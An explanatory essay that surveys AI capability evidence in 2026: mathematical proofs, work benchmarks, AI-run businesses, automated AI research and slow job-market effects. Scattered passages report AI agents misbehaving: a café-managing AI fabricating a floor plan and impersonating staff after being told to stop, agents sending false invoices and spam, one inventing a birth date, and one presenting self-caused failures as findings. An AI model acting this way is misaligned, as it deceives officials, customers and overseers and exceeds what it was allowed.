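Skill doesn't carry over perfectly even between mathematics and programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These differences are large on a scale where the two models' overall scores are two points apart.

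Success on public programming tests also doesn't carry over fully to companies' own code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on private code licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best model, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, whereas AI had already reached 81% on the public test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The private tasks may be harder, and there are only ten of them, so the exact figure means little. Still, each company has its own rules and ways of writing code, and a model can't have learned those from the internet.

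Developers can also train models directly on office work instead of relying on skills carrying over from mathematics and programming. They can pay professionals to write office tasks with marking schemes, then have an AI model mark the attempts. This makes some office work checkable, but the training depends on accurate marking. In Epoch AI's November trial, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a model trained by such a marker would learn to repeat the marker's faults. Direct training also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a higher score on an office test could come from skills carrying over or from training on similar tasks.

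### What AI has proved in mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The model proved that some arrangements exceed this limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

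On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question from the late 1970s about two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a large *n*-by-*n* table both formulas have an enormous number of terms, but a known shortcut gives the determinant in about n³ steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it requires is not bounded by any fixed power of *n*. Lance Fortnow, who studies such questions, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

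A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

### New ideas or a thorough search?

In Wiblin's account, the unit distance result seems to have come more from diligence than from a flash of genius. The model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them until only one was left, and kept at that one until it succeeded. It was a general language model and used no mathematical software. All the ingredients of the disproof were in the published literature.

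Mathematicians had missed the result partly because most of them believed the conjecture and so rarely tried to refute it. The proof also uses a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. It is very laborious, and one mathematician had tried the same approach but given up, with no guarantee that it would work.

None of this shows that the model lacked ideas. Wiblin points out that human mathematicians also mostly apply familiar tools methodically. There are also far too many possible arguments for a blind search to work, so the model needed some way to pick out the promising ones.

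VP ≠ VNP is even harder to attribute to search. The right examples can refute a conjecture like Erdős's, but no number of examples can show that a fast method doesn't exist. A proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

In July, Wiblin was unsure what to make of the unit distance result. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had used on other problems without success, and the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived. It had arrived by October, when Todd reported hundreds of solved problems and admitted he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. OpenAI's results that month included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026),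 Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

AI can produce new ideas in mathematics, but that doesn't show that it can do so at work. The method that succeeded on the unit distance problem depends on easy, reliable checking. The model could abandon an approach once its reasoning showed that the approach failed. A manager with a failing shop can also list ten strategies, but can't rule out nine of them just by reasoning.

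### Short office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known test of single office tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, which come from 44 mostly digital occupations. In one task, the AI has to write a formal report for a chief of police on buying new duty rifles. Graders choose whether they prefer the AI's work or a professional's.

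When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But the graders were now AI models instead of people, and Hong's finding that models favor their own work is a reason to doubt them. Wiblin replies that less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human answers, so AI must have improved a good deal. That seems right, although human graders might well rate the AI's current work less favorably.

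The required standard matters as much as the grader. Fortune (2026) reported an MIT study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning usable without edits. Models from late 2025 reached 7 on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however long they had to work. Newer models would presumably do better, but an employer who needs excellent work will still wait longer than one who needs adequate work.

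### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, and an AI passes a project only if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects and earned $1,720. Scale AI examined hundreds of failures and found that 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% included incomplete or unusable files, such as videos that stopped early or empty folders. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

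A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months looks like a transformation, but it may reflect a smaller change in ability. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and the AI meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the project is then

P = p²⁰

A 2.5% pass rate corresponds to a *p* of about 83%, and a 41.3% pass rate corresponds to about 96%. On these assumptions, AI went from missing one requirement in six to missing one in 23, so a fourfold fall in errors produced a sixteenfold rise in finished projects. Real requirements aren't independent, but a similar effect appears on any test where one serious fault means failure.

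The same arithmetic applies to AA-Briefcase, a mid-2026 test of month-long assignments in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The AI has to sort through thousands of disorganised files, balance what different people in a company want and produce complex documents. Wiblin reports that Fable, the best model, met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. If each task had 20 requirements, Fable could get that score while meeting five-sixths of them on average. An employer would still need someone to find and fix what it missed.

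A low score doesn't always mean that the work is messy. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores just 12% across eleven valuable fields. But these include software engineering and cybersecurity, two of AI's strongest subjects, so the score is probably low largely because the questions are hard.

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, which is closer to a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. Each task had a list of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. This isn't comparable with the 65% in the MIT study, which is the share of tasks that AI did acceptably. Epoch AI's figure is the share of requirements met on tasks that AI failed.

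The models often made errors of judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style and asked for a graphic to match, it included too much information, while a human designer drew a simple chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

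In November Epoch AI tested six models, including newer ones, and graded their work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which is almost the opposite of the patient elimination that disproved Erdős's conjecture. This suggests that AI's habits in mathematics don't automatically appear in tasks where the model gets no signal that its first attempt was poor.

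These averages also slightly understate what AI can do, because Epoch AI drops a task from the test once AI can do it. It had already removed basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and which Epoch AI now partly automates in its own work.

### Running a business

Running a business involves doing many different tasks and deciding which ones to do. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests this by having a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scoring it on the money left at the end. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. According to Wiblin, models start with $500, and a year before his July episode they were finishing with about $1,000.

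Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make more than $60,000, and even Astra makes only about a quarter of that. Models tend not to stop to work out a winning strategy, which involves bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin goods. Some recent models have also scored worse because their developers trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics, so a lower score can reflect better behaviour rather than less skill.

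Andon Labs also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Two weeks after the café opened, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a cheerful account. Wiblin found that by July, about two months after opening, the café had sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. The AI manager had hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for outdoor seating. It had also made up the floor plan in that application, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and twice impersonated Andon Labs staff to try to get an alcohol licence, the second time after being told to stop.

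The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The AI handled day-to-day operations tolerably but did almost no long-term planning. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy. Many cafés and shops run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't show that AI is worse than a typical new owner. The false floor plan and the impersonation are more worrying, because few employers would keep a manager responsible for either.

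Two later trials let models choose their own businesses. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that providers blocked it, so it began sending strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. These made up most of the trial's $12,431 in false bills. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. Muse chose to sit idle for more than 40 hours.

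Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December, used newer models and stricter rules. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money.

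| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Ranking by profit favours inactivity. Astra came first because it spent little on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable sold energy-code reports to builders and also sold same-day funeral programmes. It refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up.

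Fable was closer to breaking even than its loss suggests. All its sales came from Google advertisements, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, that would have cut the combined loss on its five businesses from $1,013 to about $70. These figures exclude the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish. Eleven sales are too few for a reliable estimate, and a human founder would rarely make a profit within 77 hours either. A year-long trial with human competitors would be much more informative.

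### Is the gap closing?

Skill in mathematics and programming probably does carry over to projects with a clear brief. Wiblin complains that no test can compare the pace of progress on clean and messy tasks, because their scores measure such different things. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, allow a rough comparison. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result went from one success for every 39 failures to about seven successes for every ten failures, a 27-fold improvement in the odds in thirteen months. On FrontierMath, AI went from 40% to 94%, a 24-fold improvement in the odds in about nine months. AI therefore improved a little more slowly on freelance projects than on mathematics. This is only weak evidence, because the same change in odds may require a larger gain in ability on one test than on the other.

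There is less evidence about how AI handles open-ended responsibility. AI in real businesses brought in no revenue in September and $826 in December, but the models, rules and starting money all differed between the two months. Wiblin says models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. He would treat a profitable AI-run shop as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

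The remaining faults are also harder to describe now. In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but simple errors and invented facts no longer explained the difference. That fits Epoch AI's results, where the models' work looked finished and the problem was what it emphasised. Such faults are hard to remove through training because someone has to recognise them first. Mollick's definition leaves out most jobs, since they also involve dealing with other people and the physical world.

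### Physical work

At the café in Stockholm, AI orders the supplies and two people make the coffee. Robots have been harder to train than chatbots, partly because the internet holds a lot of text but few records of how to move a hand. It is quickly clear whether a robot has dropped a cup, but each attempt takes time, wears out equipment and may leave a mess for someone to clean up.

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a promising result from the robotics company Skild. Its S1 model watches a video of an unfamiliar task and then attempts it with no change to its weights, much as a language model learns from its context window. After pretraining on 100,000 hours of data, S1 scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks. A version trained with the same data and computing power, but instructed in words, scored 9%. Skild designed the measure itself and scores success step by step, so S1 may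 not have completed 66% of the tasks.

A 17-year-old who has slept eight hours a night has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours. By that crude measure, S1 has had about as much experience as the teenage driver in Yann LeCun's example, who can do far more with it. But S1's large advantage over the version given instructions in words lends some support to LeCun's case for learning from video.

Benaich, who invests in robotics companies, thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment". GPT-2 was a 2019 language model that could write passable paragraphs but was not reliable enough for serious work. Programmers began to trust AI agents with long projects in about December 2025, more than six years later. If robots took as long, they would reach a similar point in 2032 or 2033. They could get there sooner because developers have more money and better methods than in 2019. But companies have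 to build every robot, while they can copy software instantly, so it could also take longer.

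## Could AI that does AI research shorten the wait?

AI is already speeding up AI research, which will probably bring general AI somewhat closer. It could cut the wait from decades to a few years, but only if the parts of research that AI can't speed up don't hold back the rest and skill at AI research soon leads to skill at other work. Well-informed people disagree about both conditions.

### The feedback argument

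Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI, so progress could accelerate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible endpoint called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In mid-2026 the company wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

In the fastest scenario, AI would make itself smarter by improving its own algorithms on computers its developer already has. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, calls this a software intelligence explosion. It would not have to wait for new chip factories, which take years to build, whereas a developer can change an algorithm in an afternoon.

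### When does growth speed up?

A simple model from the economics of research makes the argument more exact. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the same chips do what used to take twice as many. Let *R* be research effort, the total work that people and AI put in. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

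The constant *c* sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling effort doubles the pace when λ = 1, but has a smaller effect when λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the pace by about 30% unless effort rises.

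While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, more efficient software means more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. If *R* rises in step with *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. But accelerating growth isn't necessarily explosive. The table shows how long ten doublings of *A*, a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

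| β | λ/β | Growth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | Slows down | 16.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | Stays steady | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | Speeds up | 7.5 years |
| 0.2 | 3 | Speeds up sharply | 3.9 years |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for what is in effect the ratio λ/β, which allows for anything from a fizzle to an explosion. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in a single year once AI can do all AI research, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Estimates of the ratio come from research done by people, and the ratio could be quite different when AI does the research.

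The table also leaves out the initial jump in *R*. Suppose a company's AI researchers suddenly did ten times as much research as its staff had done. With λ at 0.6, growth would immediately become four times as fast. Ten doublings would then take under two years with β at 0.5, and just over four years with β at 0.75, even though growth keeps slowing in the second case. Automated research could therefore bring general AI much closer without any explosion.

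### What happens to the work AI can't speed up

The usual reply is that the slowest part of a job limits the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster but leaves the rest alone. The first 60 days shrink to 6, the other 40 stay as they were, and the project takes 46 days. It runs about 2.2 times faster, not ten times. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

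where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate more than 90% of the work.

Experiments are often the hardest part of AI research to speed up. If a model needs three weeks of training on a company's chips, it still needs three weeks even when AI writes the code in a minute.

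But the calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If AI makes thinking much faster while computing power for experiments stays scarce, they can think harder about which experiments to run. Cotra (2026) allows for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a model that gives labour and experimental computing power equal weight. In that model, ten times the labour with the same computing power produces about 3.2 times the output (√10).

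Cotra estimates how much faster research labour would have to become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, which AI hasn't accelerated, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Squaring those numbers gives a speed-up in labour of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to maybe ten times. That is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, which is different from giving each one ten assistants.

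Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with a tenfold speed-up in labour. But a sceptic could argue that if a tenfold speed-up is hard to believe, so is a doubling of progress due to AI.

### How much research AI does now

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

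The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. They presumably kept back many that they expected it to get wrong, so 46% is not a sound value for *p* in the formula above. The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as they come to trust their tools, which would make the improvement larger than it looks.

Other figures measure how much AI the researchers use. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users $23,000. In September the company reported 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. It therefore includes any time agents spend on bad ideas.

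Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points to a more telling pattern in OpenAI's November data. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, and they were changing far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power would produce this pattern, because AI would be writing code for more experiments than the chips could run. Alternatively, the researchers may have run larger or better-chosen experiments. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in 2026, so a flat number of experiments doesn't mean that progress was flat.

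Anthropic's figures from the spring are also about coding. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude Code's success rate on open-ended problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May, and on trivial ones only from just under 80% to about 90%. The gains were therefore largest on the work that most resembles research. Even so, Anthropic then thought the most likely outcome was that AI would keep speeding up engineering while people kept control of model research.

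### How much faster progress has become

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

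METR compared how fast scores rose on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

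METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica accepts that the limitations are serious but considers the main finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

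Even the lower estimate would matter if the speedup lasted. Progress that would take 24 years at the old pace would take 12 years at double the pace and about 17 at 1.4 times the pace. But METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and there is no comparable estimate for the messy work that AI is worst at.

Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of employees, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how inaccurately people answer such surveys. The same doubts apply to the twelvefold speed-up that Cotra mentions.

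### Can AI choose what to try?

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick a promising question and the experiment that will answer it. Taste matters more when computing power is scarce, because a well-chosen experiment can replace several bad ones.

saanyaojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, describes how Anthropic tested this. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions and showed Claude models each session up to that point. The models proposed a next step, and another Claude model judged whether it was better than the step the researcher had taken. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% the following April.

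Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone somewhat off course. A club chess player would often beat a grandmaster in a test made up of positions where the grandmaster had blundered. So 64% doesn't show that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and the 51% from the year before looks rather poor. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the selection affected both models, though the judge may have just preferred the newer model's style. A fairer test would use moments chosen at random and have people judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

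Human researchers did better than models in a test of judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The answers were compared with the preferences of experienced researchers, who had first discussed their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. However, the experts could be wrong, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

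### Kokotajlo and Erdil: are the chips enough?

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil traced most of their disagreement to whether AI can keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, for long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

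Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and today's weaknesses to disappear as it does, including AI's need for so much data. His conclusion requires λ to be larger than β at the start and the feedback to continue through many doublings, even as the chips stay the same and the easy ideas run out.

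Erdil's argument therefore depends on computing power being scarce. OpenAI's flat count of experiments gives it some support, although AI that chose better experiments could learn more with the same chips. James Tillman and Tom Davidson of Forethought discuss the further difficulty that some of the best ideas work only at large scale. Their examples are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which uses only part of the network for each piece of text). A million AI researchers with tiny experimental budgets might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. But they might also learn to predict large-scale results from a series of small experiments, as human researchers already do to some extent.

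Erdil expects AI to keep improving. He predicts that in 2027 robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. He and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities aren't very far apart, and that either one is high enough for society to need a plan.

### Patel: does AI research resemble mathematics?

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job made it much less useful than one would expect from its test scores. He still believes this, and says GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. But progress in mathematics changed his mind about the date. Within about two years, AI went from school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

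In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research will go the same way as mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and a proof may be worth little to them unless it leads to new concepts. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes its model better, which it can measure. Persistence and a wide knowledge of earlier work might be enough to find such changes. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many of its ingredients were already known.

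The first half of Patel's conclusion depends on the premise that AI doesn't need deep research insight. That is plausible for improvements to an existing method. The transformer is a less convincing example, because the right combination of old ideas is much easier to see once people know the answer.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers the critic Cindy Wu, who argues that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A company that optimises a poor measure gets a model that is good only at that measure. Patel suggests several measures that he thinks are hard to game. A company could test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. It could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity.

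These would be useful, but although models improved sharply in 2026 at predicting text and playing unfamiliar games, they still lost money running businesses.

The second half of Patel's conclusion depends on how broad a range of skills AI needs. He thinks AI could remain worse than people at almost everything except AI research and still bring about general AI, because a better learning method helps with every subject. For example, Google's researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for conversation and images. Developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, then found them useful elsewhere. Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress into one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

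Better data also contributed to that progress, and AI researchers can't create all of it. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than network design did. Patel finds it reassuring that the data improved mainly through better filtering and more artificial text, which are both jobs for machine-learning researchers. But the study used public pretraining datasets, so it provides little evidence about the tasks and marking schemes that developers buy from lawyers, accountants and other professionals, or about experience that nobody has recorded.

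Tadepalli's objection, that an automated AI researcher won't necessarily become expert in everything else quickly, therefore applies to Patel too. If what's missing is a learning method as efficient as a person's, automated researchers might find it within a year or two, and the new system could then learn a trade from a few weeks of ordinary instruction. If AI instead needs a long record of decisions and their consequences in each trade, faster research would help much less, because it couldn't make those consequences arrive any sooner.

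## If AI is so capable, why has employment changed so little?

Employment has changed little because most firms still use AI lightly, and because AI usually does part of a job rather than all of it. Some sceptics infer from the nearly normal job market that general AI, or at least its effects, must be distant. The evidence supports the claim about effects better than the claim about general AI itself, because the job market would probably look much the same today whether general AI were three years away or thirty. Even so, AI able to do whole jobs might spread much faster than today's AI has.

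### Why a capable technology can take decades to matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI's effects will be gradual. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

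They separate four steps, which Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk given in July, illustrates with software:

1. Capability: developers train models that can write code.
2. Products: companies turn the models into coding agents that a programmer can use.
3. Early adoption: programmers try the agents and find out which ways of working with them produce sound software.
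4. Adaptation: companies reorganise around the new tools. Narayanan thinks this takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

His main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which didn't work. The gains came once they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and so lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people. All this took about 40 years.

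Unreliability slows adoption too. Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent processes 70% of a firm's invoices correctly and always succeeds on the same kinds, the firm can give it those and leave the rest to staff, but if any invoice might go wrong, somebody has to check them all.

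*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI mostly speeds up the writing. The paper cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan estimates that writing code is perhaps a third of the work. If that third took no time, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast, a 50% gain, so a 30% gain is already more than half of what faster writing could deliver.

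Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. Narayanan points out that AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is always more to translate.

### Would AI that can do whole jobs spread faster?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding and delivering even as models improve. They argue that when AI learns to make one kind of decision, people move on to harder ones. But by most definitions, general AI could make those harder decisions too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, and sees no reason why it shouldn't. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, then train the next model on the recordings.

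theahura thinks that if AI could do everything better than people, it would follow almost by definition that no jobs remained. That is too quick. Parents may still want a human teacher, the law may require a human signature, and for some work AI may cost more than a salary. But the basic objection is a good one, because it shows that the Princeton argument partly assumes that AI will stay limited.

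The factory comparison also weakens if AI can do whole jobs. Electricity replaced the steam engine but not the workers, so owners had to reorganise what the workers did. An AI that could do an entire desk job could use the same emails and software as the person it replaced, and help with any reorganising that remained. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the jobs debate describes another worry, that competition from businesses built around AI could speed up layoffs. An established insurer might need twenty years to rebuild its departments, but a new insurer with no departments to rebuild could start taking its customers within two or three.

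Nobody has seen this happen yet, and the businesses that researchers have handed over to AI have lost money. Narayanan also warns that a straight swap is what the factory owners hoped for. His stronger argument is that even if AI becomes good enough to work alone, societies can insist that a person answer for the result, as liability law and professional rules already require in many fields. Such rules would slow adoption much more in medicine than in marketing.

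Narayanan thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, and in that sense he agrees with people who say general AI has arrived. In the same talk, he said AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI's mathematical results since then have weakened that claim, but his argument that adoption is slow doesn't depend on it.

### How many firms and workers use AI?

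The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of US businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and by late 2025 about 10% had. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). This broader question raised the share to about 18% without any sudden change in what firms did.

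Growth since then has been moderate. The share ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that it had reached a quarter by December 2026.

Most US firms are small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work for them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

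Surveys of workers give even higher figures. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, while 16% used it daily. The 53% would include someone who has a chatbot polish an email every few months, so the daily figure is a better guide to whether AI could have changed how many people an employer needs.

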